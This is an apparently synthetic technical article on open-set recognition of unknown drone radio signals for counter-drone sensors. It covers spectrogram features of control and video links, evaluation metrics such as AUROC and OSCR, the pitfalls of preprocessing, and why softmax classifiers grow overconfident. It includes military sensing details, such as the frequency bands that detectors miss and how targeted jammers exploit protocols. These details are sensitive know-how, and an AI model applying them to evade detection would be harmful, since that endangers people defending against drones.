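# Open-set recognition of unknown drone radio signals in counter-drone sensing

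## What counter-drone radio sensors must do when a signal is new

Counter-drone systems detect and identify small unmanned aircraft and, where the law permits, stop them. Many of these systems include radio receivers, because many drones receive flight commands by radio from a controller on the ground and send back video and flight data. Software compares each signal with a library of recorded drone links, or feeds it to a neural network trained on such recordings, and reports the type of drone.

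A counter-drone receiver may pick up a control or video link that matches nothing in its signal library. A classifier trained on a fixed list of drone types has to report a type from that list, however poor the fit. Open-set recognition, a branch of machine learning, adds the option of reporting "unknown".

New drone radio links appear often. *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (Liu, Meer and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to changes in hardware, firmware and models. In war, the changes are deliberate. Haladei (2025), in *Russian Shahed and Gerbera drones form radio network for real-time control*, relayed a warning from Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian military radio specialist. Russia had been fitting its Shahed attack drones with a Chinese-made modem that works between 1300 and 1500 MHz, but captured aircraft now also carried modems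 for other bands, including one from another maker. A signal library that covers only the earlier modem has no entry for the new signals, even though the aircraft is familiar.

### From the antenna to the operator

*Counter-UAS Selection Considerations* (2025), a US Department of Homeland Security slide deck advising first responders on buying equipment, divides the work of countering unmanned aircraft systems (UAS) into four steps: detect, track or locate, classify or identify, and mitigate (stop the drone). For a radio sensor, it helps to divide the early steps further. The sensor has to detect an emission, decide whether it comes from a drone, name the type and report it. Each step processes only the signals that the previous step passed on.

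To detect a drone, a receiver must cover the right frequencies and sit somewhere with little enough radio noise for the signal to stand out. DHS estimates that the extra radio traffic inside a stadium on game day, about 10 decibels, cuts a sensor's range to some 30% of normal. In June 2026 Beskrestnov reported that Russia's cheap Molniya strike drones had begun sending video between 4.1 and 4.5 GHz, which most detectors cover poorly or not at all, according to Ukrinform's *Russian forces begin using Molnia drones*. A classifier cannot identify a signal that the receiver does not pick up. Detectors can also miss a drone that switches to a different kind of signal. Mukhina (2026), in *Russia is switching its cheap Molniya strike drones to digital video*, passed on Beskrestnov's warning that detectors for analogue video will miss the new digital links.

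The sensor must next determine whether the emitter, the device sending the radio signal, is a drone or its controller. Wi-Fi routers and Bluetooth devices share the busiest drone bands. According to the US Department of Defense's *Counter-UAS Operations*, sensors tell them apart by measuring frequency, signal strength, bandwidth, power, modulation type and timing, but not the content of the message. Much of this is visible in a spectrogram, an image of signal power over time and frequency, where a drone's video typically forms large blocks and its control signal small ones.

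DHS uses "classification" for naming a broad category, such as the maker or the protocol (the rules that fix a link's bandwidth, burst timing, frequency changes and modulation), and "identification" for naming something narrower, such as the exact model or the modem's address. It warns that developers, operators and agencies do not all use the words this way.

The result then goes to an operator, and perhaps also to a jammer or a camera that turns toward the target. Products differ in how they handle a failed match. DroneShield, which makes counter-drone equipment, says its RfAI-3 software generates a new signature for an unfamiliar signal and shows it to the operator with a confidence assessment. Military Aerospace's *Why counter-drone systems need to detect what they don't recognize* describes this design but gives no test figures, so it is better evidence of what buyers want than of what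 the software achieves.

### Why radio sits beside radar, cameras and microphones

Gao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* that a passive radio receiver emits nothing, uses little energy and does not depend on the size of the aircraft. Radar measures position and speed well but has trouble with low, slow, small targets and seldom reveals the exact type. Cameras work poorly in bad light and weather, and microphones in wind and traffic noise. Gao and colleagues also say that obstacles have little effect on radio sensing, which is hard to reconcile with DHS's advice that radio sensors work best with a clear line of sight.

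The Molniya drone shows how radio sensors can complement radar. It flies low and its airframe reflects radar poorly, but its video link uses transmitters of 5 to 10 watts, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's cheap Molniya drones fly too low for radar*.

DHS slides report field results for a product that combines a passive radio sensor with a small radar. The radio sensor located the drone at least once in 73% of sorties and the radar in 53%. The radio sensor's longest range was 4,514 metres, compared with 1,228 for the radar. Once the drone was in line of sight, the median time to a first location was 3 seconds for the radio sensor and 122 for the radar. The comparison favours radio because this was a light, low-power radar. Another radar in the same slides located drones out to 4,924 metres, but it gave the right class or identity on only 20 of 132 occasions (15%, though DHS prints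 11%).

Cameras and microphones mostly confirm what radar or radio sensors have found. *Unmanned Aircraft System Detection* (2019), a list of technical considerations from the US Federal Aviation Administration, notes that a camera needs a person's help to start following a target that another sensor has detected. Some products now automate this step, but the camera still needs another sensor to direct it to the target.

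Some drones give a radio sensor no signal to detect. NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming*, from November 2026, describes aircraft that take their commands through a cable. Cable-guided aircraft now make up 70% of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, according to Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*. DHS uses the term "dark" drone both for an aircraft that flies itself and for one with an unknown radio protocol. A sensor that only matches signals against a library cannot tell the two apart. But the drone with the unknown protocol still transmits, and open-set recognition tries to use that signal.

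Radar also has to deal with new drone types. *Physics-Informed Generative Augmentation for Open-Set UAV Classification* (2026) addresses the problem of distinguishing known from unknown types by their micro-Doppler signatures, the patterns that moving parts such as rotor blades add to a radar echo.

### Closed-set and open-set recognition

A signal $x$ is usually represented as a spectrogram. The known classes, $Y_K = \{1, \dots, N\}$, are the drone types in the training data. A closed-set classifier $f$ assigns every possible $x$ to one of these classes, so it is always wrong when the signal comes from a type outside $Y_K$.

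Open-set recognition brings in a second set, $Y_U$, which holds the unknown classes: types that are absent from training and may appear in use. The two sets do not overlap. The classifier may now output any member of $Y_K$ or the single extra label "unknown", and Gao and colleagues require of it that

- $f(x) = y$ whenever the true class $y$ is in $Y_K$;
- $f(x) = \text{unknown}$ whenever the true class is in $Y_U$.

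*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, stresses that a classifier must both identify inputs from known classes and reject inputs from unknown ones. Doing only one is easy, since a system can avoid misnaming new drones by rejecting every signal, and an ordinary classifier never rejects a familiar drone because it assigns every signal to a known class.

This specification is clear but hard to train for, because the training data contain no example from $Y_U$ and nobody can list its members. Every rejection method therefore relies on an assumption about where new signals will fall relative to known ones.

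Sensors must also account for background noise. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) distinguishes "known unknowns", which are training examples labeled as belonging to none of the target classes, from "unknown unknowns", which are absent from training. Recordings of background radio traffic are known unknowns. Gao and colleagues instead make background one of their 20 known classes, so their classifier can output a drone type, "background" or "unknown".

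### What "new" can mean

The definition does not specify what counts as a class, which causes much of the confusion in this field. A signal can be new because its protocol is new, because a new drone model uses a known protocol, or because it comes from another unit of a drone model already in the library.

A new protocol changes the signal itself, as happened when the Shaheds received different modems. The bandwidth, timing or modulation may differ from everything in the training data, and a rejection method could detect that difference.

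A new drone model that uses a known protocol is a harder case. In February 2026 Beskrestnov reported that Russia had begun fitting Molniya drones with a smaller version of the mesh modem (a radio that relays data between aircraft) already used on Shahed, Gerbera and Kub drones, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russian Molniya drones now seen carrying same equipment as Shahed drones* (2026). Suppose a sensor that learned to recognize the modem from Shaheds reports "Shahed" when a Molniya flies over. It has identified the radio link correctly but the aircraft incorrectly. That may be good enough for choosing a jamming pattern, but it may not be for deciding whether to take cover or launch an interceptor. Whether "unknown" would have been the better answer depends on whether the labels refer to aircraft or protocols, which many datasets do not specify.

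A signal may also come from a new unit of a known drone model. Transmitters of the same design differ slightly in amplitude and phase errors, and engineers have long used these differences to recognise individual devices. A classifier of drone types should ignore them and accept the new unit as known, but a system that checks whether a drone is one of the owner's should reject it. *A Federated Learning-based Lightweight Network with Zero Trust for UAV Authentication* (2025) describes its task as authentication, but its labels are $K$ drone types plus one label for unknown drones, so a stranger's drone of an approved model would pass.

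Published tests tend to mix these cases. Gao and colleagues train on 20 classes and withhold five: the DJI Phantom 3, the Skydroid T10, two Futaba controllers and the VBar. The training set contains close relatives of the first two (the Phantom 4 Pro and the Skydroid T12) but no Futaba or VBar device. The network rejected the Skydroid T10 most reliably, at 98.8%, despite having trained on the T12, and the VBar least reliably, at 90.0%. Five classes are too few to show whether similarity to a training class affects rejection. The class list gives models and frequency bands but not protocols, so it is hard to tell what kind of novelty the average of 96.08% measures.

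### What the errors do

The most deceptive error is to identify an unknown drone as a known model. Liu and colleagues note that closed-set classifiers often make this mistake with high confidence, so the operator sees no sign of it and may choose a response based on the wrong name. DHS explains that takeover tools imitate the drone's controller by exploiting a weakness in its protocol, and that targeted jammers copy the target's modulation and its pattern of frequency changes. If the protocol is wrong, the tool targets a link the drone isn't using, and the drone probably flies on. At a site that permits certain models, an intruder identified as one of them also looks like ordinary traffic.

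An unknown drone that the software classifies as background raises no alert. When Beskrestnov announced the Molniya's new video band, the message to soldiers was that trust in a detector should not cost them their lives, as quoted in Nasha Niva's *Russia uses 'Molniya' drones on new frequencies that most detectors cannot see* (2026). The receivers were at fault in that case, but a classifier that discards the signal has the same effect for soldiers. Radar may still detect the aircraft, but a camera that waits for a cue from the radio sensor will not.

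Labeling a known drone as unknown does less harm, because the sensor still raises an alert and only fails to identify the drone. But without the drone's protocol, operators cannot use targeted jamming. Their electronic fallback is broadband jamming, which DHS warns can disrupt Wi-Fi, phone networks and the emergency services that depend on them.

The remaining error is reporting a harmless device, such as a new wireless camera on a nearby roof, as a drone. Someone then has to investigate, and the total effort depends on how often this happens. An open-set classifier can cause the same problem even when it correctly labels the camera "unknown" because it belongs to no known class, since an operator may well read that label as "unknown drone". Military Aerospace makes the related point that an unfamiliar signal may have nothing to do with a drone, and that even a real drone's signal carries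 no information about intent. Deciding whether a signal comes from a drone therefore deserves its own step in the chain. A test whose unknown classes are all drones does not evaluate that step.

### Four measures, with invented numbers

Most rejection methods score how unfamiliar each signal looks and call it unknown when the score exceeds a rejection threshold. Raising the threshold means fewer known signals are called unknown, but more unknown signals are mistaken for known ones. The table shows results at four thresholds for a hypothetical test with 100 signals from known classes and 100 from unknown classes.

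| Setting | Known signals, right name | Known signals, wrong name | Known signals, "unknown" | Unknown signals, known name | Unknown signals, "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Strict | 70 | 0 | 30 | 10 | 90 |
| Moderate | 86 | 4 | 10 | 30 | 70 |
| Reject nothing | 94 | 6 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Known accuracy is the share of known-class signals that are named correctly with rejection on. It is 86% at the moderate setting and 70% at the strict one. Closed-set accuracy, measured with rejection off, is 94%. Papers do not always distinguish the two measures. Gao and colleagues' abstract gives 95.12% as the closed-set result, but that is known accuracy with rejection on. Their closed-set accuracy is 99.4%, so turning rejection on lowered accuracy by about four percentage points.

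The unknown rejection rate is the share of unknown-class signals that the system correctly calls unknown. It is 70% at the moderate setting and 90% at the strict one. Where background is one of the known classes, an unknown drone classified as background and one classified as a DJI Mini 2 each count as one wrong acceptance, although only the second appears on the operator's screen.

AUROC does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the chance that a random unknown signal gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a random known one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. It equals the area under a curve with the share of unknown signals wrongly accepted on the horizontal axis and the share of known signals accepted, even if misidentified, on the vertical axis. The four settings in the table give the points (0, 0), (0.1, 0.7), (0.3, 0.9) and (1, 1). The area under the straight lines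 joining them is 0.035 + 0.16 + 0.665 = 0.86.

The phrase "under whatever name" is the weakness. As *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (2022) points out, AUROC covers only the choice between known and unknown and is silent on whether the known signals get the right names. OSCR, the open-set classification rate, repairs this by changing the vertical axis to the share of known signals named correctly. *SmoothOperator* (2026) defines it as

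$$\text{OSCR} = \int_0^1 \text{CCR} \; d(\text{FPR}),$$

where CCR, the correct classification rate, is the same quantity as known accuracy, and FPR, the false positive rate, is one minus the unknown rejection rate. The curve descends from one that researchers use in open-set face recognition, according to *OpenAUC* (2022). In the table its points are (0, 0), (0.1, 0.7), (0.3, 0.86) and (1, 0.94), and the area is about 0.82.

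The gap between 0.86 and 0.82 is small because this imaginary classifier usually names known signals correctly. If it gave the right name to only half of the known signals it accepted, AUROC would stay at 0.86 because its scores would not change, but OSCR would fall to 0.43.

OSCR also has a drawback for counter-drone work, because it includes performance at thresholds few operators would use. More than three quarters of the 0.82 comes from thresholds at which the system gives a known name to 30% or more of the unknown signals. *LORD* (2023) argues that most open-set applications need high correct classification at a low false positive rate, so it reports results only for false positive rates up to 10%. *SmoothOperator* adds a figure at exactly 5%. A sensor in the field runs at one threshold at a time, and two methods with equal OSCR can differ considerably at that threshold.

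## How drone links appear in a time-frequency image

In a spectrogram, a drone's control link appears as short dashes and its video link as wide blocks. A classifier that works from spectrograms can use little besides the width, length, spacing and position of these marks.

Sazdić-Jotić, Pokrajac and colleagues (2024), in *Review of RF-based drone classification*, also count satellite navigation signals as part of a drone's radio traffic. The drone only receives these signals, so a passive sensor can't learn anything about the drone from them.

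### Control links

Most controllers use frequency hopping. The transmitter sends a burst lasting around a millisecond on one narrow channel, then sends the next on another. The receiver on the drone follows the same sequence of channels, so interference on one channel ruins only the bursts sent on it.

In *RFUAV*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025) recorded the signals of 37 drone types and measured their bursts. Burst duration ranged from 0.25 ms (Skydroid H12) to 10.73 ms (Jumper T14), and bandwidth from 2.9 to 35.12 MHz. The widest bursts were about as wide as a video signal, so bandwidth alone does not separate control from video. The hopping pattern repeated after 5 to 480 ms, but six models showed no clear repetition.

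These values can change for a single drone. The WFLY WFT09SII controller hops irregularly while it pairs with its drone, then settles into a longer pattern that looks like a triangular wave. Sazdić-Jotić and colleagues report three kinds of hopping from the DJI Mavic 2 Zoom, depending on whether it is connecting, hovering or flying. If the training data contain only drones in steady flight, a known drone that is still pairing may look like a new type.

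Control bursts that use LoRa can appear as bright diagonal lines instead of plain dashes, because LoRa modulation is built from chirps, which are tones that sweep steadily across the channel. *Resilience Analysis in Off-Grid LoRa Mesh Networks* (2026) includes a spectrogram of a LoRa transmitter that shows these lines. ExpressLRS, an open-source control link, can use LoRa, and Dudarek (2026) recorded a controller running it at 2.4 GHz and 915 MHz in *SDR-Captured Drone Controller LoRa Spectrogram Dataset*.

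### Video links

Digital video links commonly use orthogonal frequency-division multiplexing (OFDM), which splits the data among many narrow carriers placed side by side in frequency. The spacing between carriers is the inverse of the symbol duration, so each carrier's spectrum falls to zero at the centre of every other carrier, and they can overlap without interfering. Because the carriers have roughly equal power, the signal fills a flat band with sharp edges. The transmitter sends the signal in frames, which appear as rectangles in a spectrogram.

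Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LEMMO*, give detailed descriptions of 50 ms recordings from DroneRFa, the public dataset that Gao and colleagues also use. Two DJI drones show how far protocols from one maker can differ:

| | Inspire 2 | Mini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Lightbridge | OcuSync 3.0 |
| Control bursts in 50 ms | 3 | 10 |
| Width of a burst | 1.29–1.33 MHz | 2.57–2.75 MHz |
| Length of a burst | 2.18–2.22 ms | 0.58–0.64 ms |
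| Width of the video band | 10 MHz | 20 MHz |

In both drones the control bursts also use OFDM internally, so a link can hop and use OFDM at once.

Different drone models can also leave nearly the same trace. In *Robust Low-Cost Drone Detection and Classification Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Glüge, Nyfeler and colleagues (2024) measured bursts of 2.18 ms from the Phantom 4 Pro's controller, matching the burst length for the Inspire 2. However, Sazdić-Jotić and colleagues give 6 ms for the Phantom 4 Pro's hops. The drone's operating mode may explain the difference, or the two groups may have defined a hop differently.

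The length of a video block varies too. Shi and colleagues measured 200 blocks from DJI drones and found that the FPV Combo uses five lengths, from about 1.08 to 5.13 ms, while the Mavic 3 Pro, Mini 3 and Mini 4 Pro each switch between two. They suggest that a detector should treat each of the FPV Combo's five block shapes as a separate target.

Analogue video appears as an unbroken band, strongest around the carrier, because the transmitter continuously varies the frequency of a single carrier with the camera's picture signal. It lacks the frames and sharp edges of OFDM. A detector that searches for one of these shapes can easily miss the other, which is why the Molniya's move to digital video worried Beskrestnov.

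Video often occupies a different band from control. In *Controller-Only False Confirmation in Passive RF UAV Link Detection* (2026), the most important frequencies for detecting a Hubsan drone were 5765–5775 MHz, where its video link operates, with weaker peaks at 2420–2430 MHz. A Phantom was harder to detect because its signal overlapped with the 2.4 GHz activity of the controller and phone. The study also found that a detector could score well against background recordings even though nobody had tested its response to a controller switched on without a drone. A control trace shows that somebody is transmitting, but the aircraft may still be on the ground.

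### Telemetry, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth

Telemetry is the drone's report of its battery level, position and speed. It needs little capacity and often travels inside the video stream or in short bursts back to the controller, so it may not leave a separate trace in the image. Some drones also send broadcast frames. *Dim and Small Target Detection for Drone Broadcast Frames* (2025) uses recordings that contain these frames alongside frequency-hopping control signals, OFDM video, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. Judging by its title, the frames are easy to overlook.

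Wi-Fi also uses OFDM, usually in channels 20 MHz wide or more, so a Wi-Fi transmission can look like a block of drone video. Bluetooth hops between channels of 1 or 2 MHz and can look like a control link. Regularity is a more useful clue. Shi and colleagues note that a drone's control bursts keep a fixed width and length, whereas Wi-Fi traffic comes and goes with demand. Glüge and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Swinney and Woods in which Bluetooth disturbed drone recognition more than Wi-Fi did. A drone that uses ordinary Wi-Fi as its link produces the same kind of blocks as other Wi-Fi traffic.

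### From IQ samples to an image

The receiver shifts a band of radio frequencies down to around zero and measures two numbers at each instant, the in-phase value $I$ and the quadrature value $Q$. These form one complex sample, $r[n] = I[n] + jQ[n]$, whose length is the signal's amplitude and whose angle is its phase. A receiver that takes 100 million complex samples a second covers a band 100 MHz wide, enough for the whole 2.4 GHz band. The receiver in *A2A-UAV* (2026) takes 125 million samples a second and produces about 500 megabytes of data each second, so each stored capture lasts only 0.125 seconds.

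Software cuts the stream into slices of equal length, one per image. When Glüge and colleagues took an earlier classifier out of the laboratory, its 1.2 ms slices proved too short. The drones sent bursts of 1.3 to 2 ms separated by gaps of 60 to 600 ms, so the output switched to "drone" at every burst and back to "noise" in every gap. The team then moved to slices of about 75 ms.

**Short-time Fourier transform.** A Fourier transform finds how much of each frequency a signal contains, but over a whole slice it would lose track of when each frequency occurred. The short-time version applies the transform to a short window of $M$ samples, moves the window forward by $H$ samples and repeats:

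$$X[t,k] = \sum_{n=0}^{M-1} r[n + tH]\, w[n]\, e^{-j2\pi kn/M}$$

Here $t$ indexes the window positions, which are the image's columns, and $k$ indexes the frequencies, which are its rows. The weights $w[n]$ taper the samples towards both ends of the window, because an abrupt cut would spread power into neighbouring frequencies. If $H$ is smaller than $M$, successive windows overlap.

A nearby drone's signal can be millions of times stronger than the noise, so on a linear scale everything else would look black. Expressing the power in decibels, as $P[t,k] = 20\log_{10}|X[t,k]|$, makes weak signals visible.

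**Min-max scaling.** Gao and colleagues then stretch each image so that its weakest cell becomes 0 and its strongest becomes 1:

$$\hat{X}[t,k] = \frac{P[t,k] - \min P}{\max P - \min P}$$

They do this so that a nearby drone does not dominate training merely because it is louder.

Many image networks expect a fixed input size. *Cognitive Fusion of ZC Sequences and Time-Frequency Images* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) converts its time-frequency data to a colour image and shrinks it to 224 by 224 pixels. With a 100 MHz band, each row then covers about 446 kHz. A 1.3 MHz-wide burst still spans three rows, but a 500 kHz-wide LoRa chirp shrinks to one or two and loses its diagonal shape.

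The colour scale of a time-frequency image affects how accurately a network recognises drone signals. Shi and colleagues trained a network on strong signals from five DJI drones and tested it at SNRs from −20 to 20 dB. Changing only the colour scale raised its average accuracy from 48.95% to 58.16%. At SNRs of 10 dB or more, every colour scale gave at least 97%, so the choice matters mainly for weak signals.

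### Time resolution against frequency resolution

A window of $M$ samples, taken at $f_s$ samples a second, lasts $M/f_s$ seconds and can separate frequencies roughly $f_s/M$ apart. These two values multiply to 1, so a longer window gives finer frequency resolution but coarser time resolution. Overlapping the windows adds columns and makes the image smoother, but it does not remove this trade-off.

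Shi and colleagues show how window length changes the image of a DJI Mini 4 Pro signal recorded at 100 million samples a second. With 8 samples per window, each row covers 12.5 MHz, and the video block is visible but has no clear edges, while the control bursts disappear. At 64 samples, the edges of the 20 MHz video block appear. At 512 samples, the rows are 195 kHz apart, and control and video are clearly separated. Very long windows blur the signal in time. At 65,536 samples, the window lasts 0.66 ms and the hops start to run together. At 524,288 samples, or 5.2 ms, separate video blocks merge into one.

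Within the sensible range, window length made little difference to the classifier. Average accuracy was 56.13% with 32-sample windows, peaked at 58.28% with 256 and was 58.16% with 1,024. However, all five drones in that test send wide video blocks, which are visible even in a coarse image. Window length might have mattered more for a set of controllers with narrow bursts.

Sazdić-Jotić and colleagues report a comparison of the short-time Fourier transform with two alternatives. The wavelet transform varies its window length with frequency, and the Wigner-Ville distribution gives finer detail but adds false traces between real ones. The same network identified drone types with 96.6% accuracy from short-time Fourier images, 96.2% from wavelet images and 86.0% from Wigner-Ville images.

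### A worked example

Gao and colleagues cut their recordings into slices of 300,000 samples, each lasting 3 ms at 100 million samples a second. The transform turns each slice into a 775 by 775 matrix. If the matrix wasn't resized afterwards, its size is enough to work out the transform's approximate settings.

A window of $M$ complex samples gives $M$ frequency rows, so $M$ is 775. The window lasts 7.75 microseconds and each row covers

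$$\frac{100\ \text{MHz}}{775} \approx 129\ \text{kHz}.$$

The number of columns is roughly the slice length divided by the step, so the step is about 300,000 / 775 ≈ 387 samples, or 3.9 microseconds. This is half a window, so successive windows overlap by about 50%. With this overlap, a slice of $L$ samples and a window of $M$ samples give an image with about $2L/M$ columns. The image is square when $M = \sqrt{2L} = \sqrt{600{,}000} \approx 775$, which explains the window length.

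At this scale, a control burst from the Mini 3 Pro is about 20 rows high and 155 columns long. An Inspire 2 burst is only 10 rows high but about 570 columns long, nearly three quarters of the image. A classifier should easily tell them apart. The Mini 3 Pro sent ten bursts in 50 ms, or one every 5 ms on average, so a 3 ms slice usually contains one burst or none, which is too few to show their spacing. The images in Yu's *DroneRFb-Spectra* (2024) fit 50 ms into 512 columns, so they show the rhythm of the hops, but a 0.6 ms burst is only six columns long.

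### What the image leaves out

Each cell of the transform is a complex number with a magnitude and a phase, but the logarithmic image keeps only the magnitude. The phase carries much of the modulation's fine structure and some of the small hardware errors that distinguish one transmitter from another of the same design. Li, Wu and colleagues feed raw IQ samples to their model partly for this reason.

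Losing phase may not matter much for naming drone types. *HSCP* (2025) describes the loss as an advantage because an image of power alone is less sensitive to echoes and to frequency shifts from the drone's motion. Glüge and colleagues report that at −12 dB SNR, their earlier networks reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) of 84.2% with spectrogram data and 41.3% with raw samples, with no difference at 0 dB or above. This result favours the Fourier transform but does not settle whether phase helps. Their newer system preserves phase by keeping the real and imaginary parts of the transform as two layers.

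Min-max scaling also removes the signal's absolute power. Even in a slice with no drone, it stretches the noise across the full range from 0 to 1. In pure random noise, the strongest of 600,000 cells lies about 11 dB above the average and the weakest about 58 dB below it, so a typical noise cell has a value near 0.8 after scaling. If the slice also contains a burst 40 dB above the noise, the burst takes the value 1 and the same noise drops below 0.6. The background level therefore depends on the strongest signal in the image, and a Wi-Fi router close to the antenna can reduce the contrast between a distant drone and the noise. A network that receives only scaled images cannot check whether a slice was quiet, so any test for silence has to come before the scaling.

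### Removing the quiet slices

Gao and colleagues apply such a test to the IQ samples. They divide each recording into 1 ms pieces and discard every piece whose signal strength is below a noise threshold. They then join the remaining pieces in order and cut the result into 3 ms slices.

When the same system was trained and tested with the quiet pieces removed from the data, it correctly rejected 96.08% of signals from unknown classes, up from 65.04% without this step. Its accuracy on known classes barely changed, from 94.60% to 95.12%. In three simpler networks, unknown rejection rose by 24 to 35 percentage points, while known accuracy changed by about half a point or less. All four networks rejected at least 87% of unknown signals after this step, so cleaning the data mattered more than the choice of network.

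The Futaba T14SG is a hopping controller and one of the classes that Gao and colleagues withhold from training. Shi and colleagues list its hop cycle as 30.1 ms, and Glüge and colleagues give its bursts as 1.4 ms long. If each cycle contains one burst, a 3 ms slice cut at random has only about a 15% chance of touching one. The other slices contain only noise but are still labelled "Futaba". A network that classifies such a slice as background is correct, but the test counts this as a wrong acceptance because background is one of the 20 known classes. Part of the 31-point gain therefore probably comes from removing test slices whose labels did not match their contents.

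The effect probably differs between known and unknown classes because the two groups contain different types of drones. Fifteen of the 20 known classes are DJI aircraft, most of which send video for much of the time and leave few empty slices. Only one of the five unknown classes is a DJI. A more worrying possibility is that the network may have learned the background noise of each recording session, which would let it name a known drone from a slice with no drone signal.

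The threshold may remove weak signals from distant drones. The test by Gao and colleagues could not show this because it used only indoor and short-range recordings. They left out the longer-range ones because many contained little or no signal. The filter also selects only by power, so a strong Wi-Fi burst passes as easily as a drone signal.

Joining the pieces also affects the image. The signal jumps where two pieces from different moments meet, which can leave a thin vertical streak across many frequencies. More seriously, joining removes the silence between bursts. The Mini 3 Pro's control link, for example, sends bursts about 5 ms apart. If it were the only signal on the air, filtering would put the 1 ms pieces that contain those bursts side by side, and the image would show the bursts roughly 1 ms apart. A controller with a 30 ms cycle would produce the same spacing. Li, Li and colleagues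 list the interval between transmissions, along with bandwidth and duration, among the features that distinguish drone protocols. In a 3 ms slice the loss is small, because the slice shows little of the interval anyway. In a 50 or 75 ms slice, the same filter would remove one of the main clues that a signal follows an unfamiliar protocol.

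## Why a closed-set classifier misnames new signals, and what score thresholds can repair

A neural network that classifies spectrograms computes a raw score, or logit, for each class in its training data. Suppose a network trained on drone types A, B and C produces the logits (9, 2, 1) for a signal from a type A drone and (5, 1, 0) for a signal from a drone type absent from training. The new signal resembles type A more than B or C, but less than a real type A signal does.

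Most classifiers then turn the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities with the softmax formula:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The probability of type A is 8103/8113, or about 0.999, for the known signal and 148.4/152.1, or about 0.976, for the unknown one. The unknown signal's top logit is 5 instead of 9, but its probability is only slightly lower, so an operator would see "type A" reported with near certainty both times.

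### What softmax compares

Dividing one softmax probability by another cancels the denominator and leaves $p_A/p_B = e^{z_A - z_B}$. The probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between logits, not on their overall level. For example, the logits (5, 1, 0) and (105, 101, 100) give identical probabilities. The denominator also has no term for any drone other than A, B and C, so their probabilities must add up to 1. A probability of 0.976 for A means that A is by far the best match if the signal comes from A, B or C, which is not the case for a new drone.

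Training does not teach the network to spread probability evenly across the classes, because every training signal has a correct class. The usual loss function, cross-entropy, is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct class, so the loss keeps falling as the correct logit rises further above the others.

An unknown signal gets a low top probability only if it falls between known types. Boult, Cruz and colleagues (2019), in *Learning and the Unknown*, describe the problem as "uncertain is not unknown". A classifier can give a low top probability to a known drone that resembles a sister model, and a high probability of type A to an unknown drone.

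### Open-space risk

A closed-set classifier assigns every possible input to one of its known classes. For example, the Inspire 2's control bursts are about 1.3 MHz wide and the Mini 3 Pro's are about 2.7 MHz wide. A classifier that separates the two drones by burst width alone, with the boundary at 2 MHz, will label every wider burst a Mini 3 Pro, including a 10 MHz burst that resembles neither drone's.

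The classifier's confidence also rises with distance from the decision boundary. If the Mini 3 Pro's logit exceeds the Inspire 2's by $5(b - 2)$, where $b$ is the burst width in MHz, a real Mini 3 Pro burst gets a Mini 3 Pro probability of 0.97. The 10 MHz burst has a logit lead of 40, so its probability differs from 1 only in the eighteenth decimal place.

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, gave this problem a formal measure. They call the region far from all training data open space, and define the open-space risk of a recognition function $f$ for one class as

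$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_O} f(x)\,dx}.$$

Here $f(x)$ is 1 where the classifier assigns the class and 0 elsewhere. $O$ is the open space that receives the label, and $S_O$ is a large ball containing both $O$ and the training examples. The risk is therefore the fraction of the labelled region that lies far from any training example.

In the burst example, if we consider widths from 0 to 20 MHz and count anything within 0.5 MHz of a training burst as near, the Mini 3 Pro label covers 18 MHz. Only the part from 2.07 to 3.25 MHz is near the training data, so the open-space risk is about 93%. This figure depends on the 20 MHz limit and the definition of "near". Scheirer and colleagues present their formula as one of several possible definitions of open-space risk.

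They then define open-set recognition as minimising the sum

$$R_O(f) + \lambda_r R_E(f),$$

where $R_E$ is the error on the training data and $\lambda_r$ sets the balance between the two. Their own method, the 1-vs-set machine, adds a second boundary to a linear classifier, so that the class occupies a slab instead of everything on one side of a line. For the Mini 3 Pro this would mean an upper limit on width as well as a lower one. A tight slab risks rejecting known drones whose transmissions vary.

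### Why ReLU networks become more confident far from their data

The burst classifier's rising confidence is a general property of networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output $\max(0, t)$ for an input $t$. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. Their result covers the convolutional and residual networks that many spectrogram classifiers use.

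A ReLU is linear on each side of zero. A whole network of them therefore divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and inside each region the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant:

$$z(x) = Vx + a$$

Now take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. The point $\alpha x$ moves outward along a straight line. Each region is convex, so the line cannot leave a region and come back to it later. Because there are finitely many regions, the line eventually enters one and stays there. From then on, the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha \langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k$, where $v_k$ is row $k$ of $V$. Let $m$ be the class with the largest $\langle v_k, x\rangle$. Its softmax probability is

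$$p_m = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq m} e^{\alpha\langle v_l - v_m,\, x\rangle + a_l - a_m}}.$$

Every $\langle v_l - v_m, x\rangle$ is negative, so each term of the sum shrinks to zero as $\alpha$ grows and the probability approaches 1. This holds for almost every starting input, provided only that no two rows of $V$ are identical. Dividing all logits by a fixed constant before softmax, a common way to make probabilities less extreme, does not change this limit.

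The proof assumes that inputs can grow without limit. Min-max scaling keeps every spectrogram cell between 0 and 1, however loud the transmitter, so the theorem does not directly apply to scaled spectrograms. A network that takes unnormalised raw IQ samples comes closer to meeting the theorem's conditions.

Limiting inputs to a fixed range does not prevent this overconfidence in practice. Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise images until ordinary networks reached 99.9% confidence, then clipped the results to the range from 0 to 1. The networks still assigned more than 95% confidence to between 98.7% and 99.9% of the clipped images, depending on the training set.

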